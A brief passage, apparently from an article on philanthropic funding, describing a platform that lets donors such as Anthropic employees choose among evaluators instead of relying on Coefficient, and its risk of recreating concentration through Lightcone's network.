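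The arrangement makes it easier for a newly rich Anthropic employee to disagree with Coefficient, since the employee needs neither a staff nor a foundation. It also lets donors rely on different evaluators in the same round. But if most of them choose the same popular evaluator, they will recreate the old concentration, and the platform recruits many of its evaluators through Lightcone's network. The platform is expected to handle $20 million, about 1 per cent of the 2026 total.
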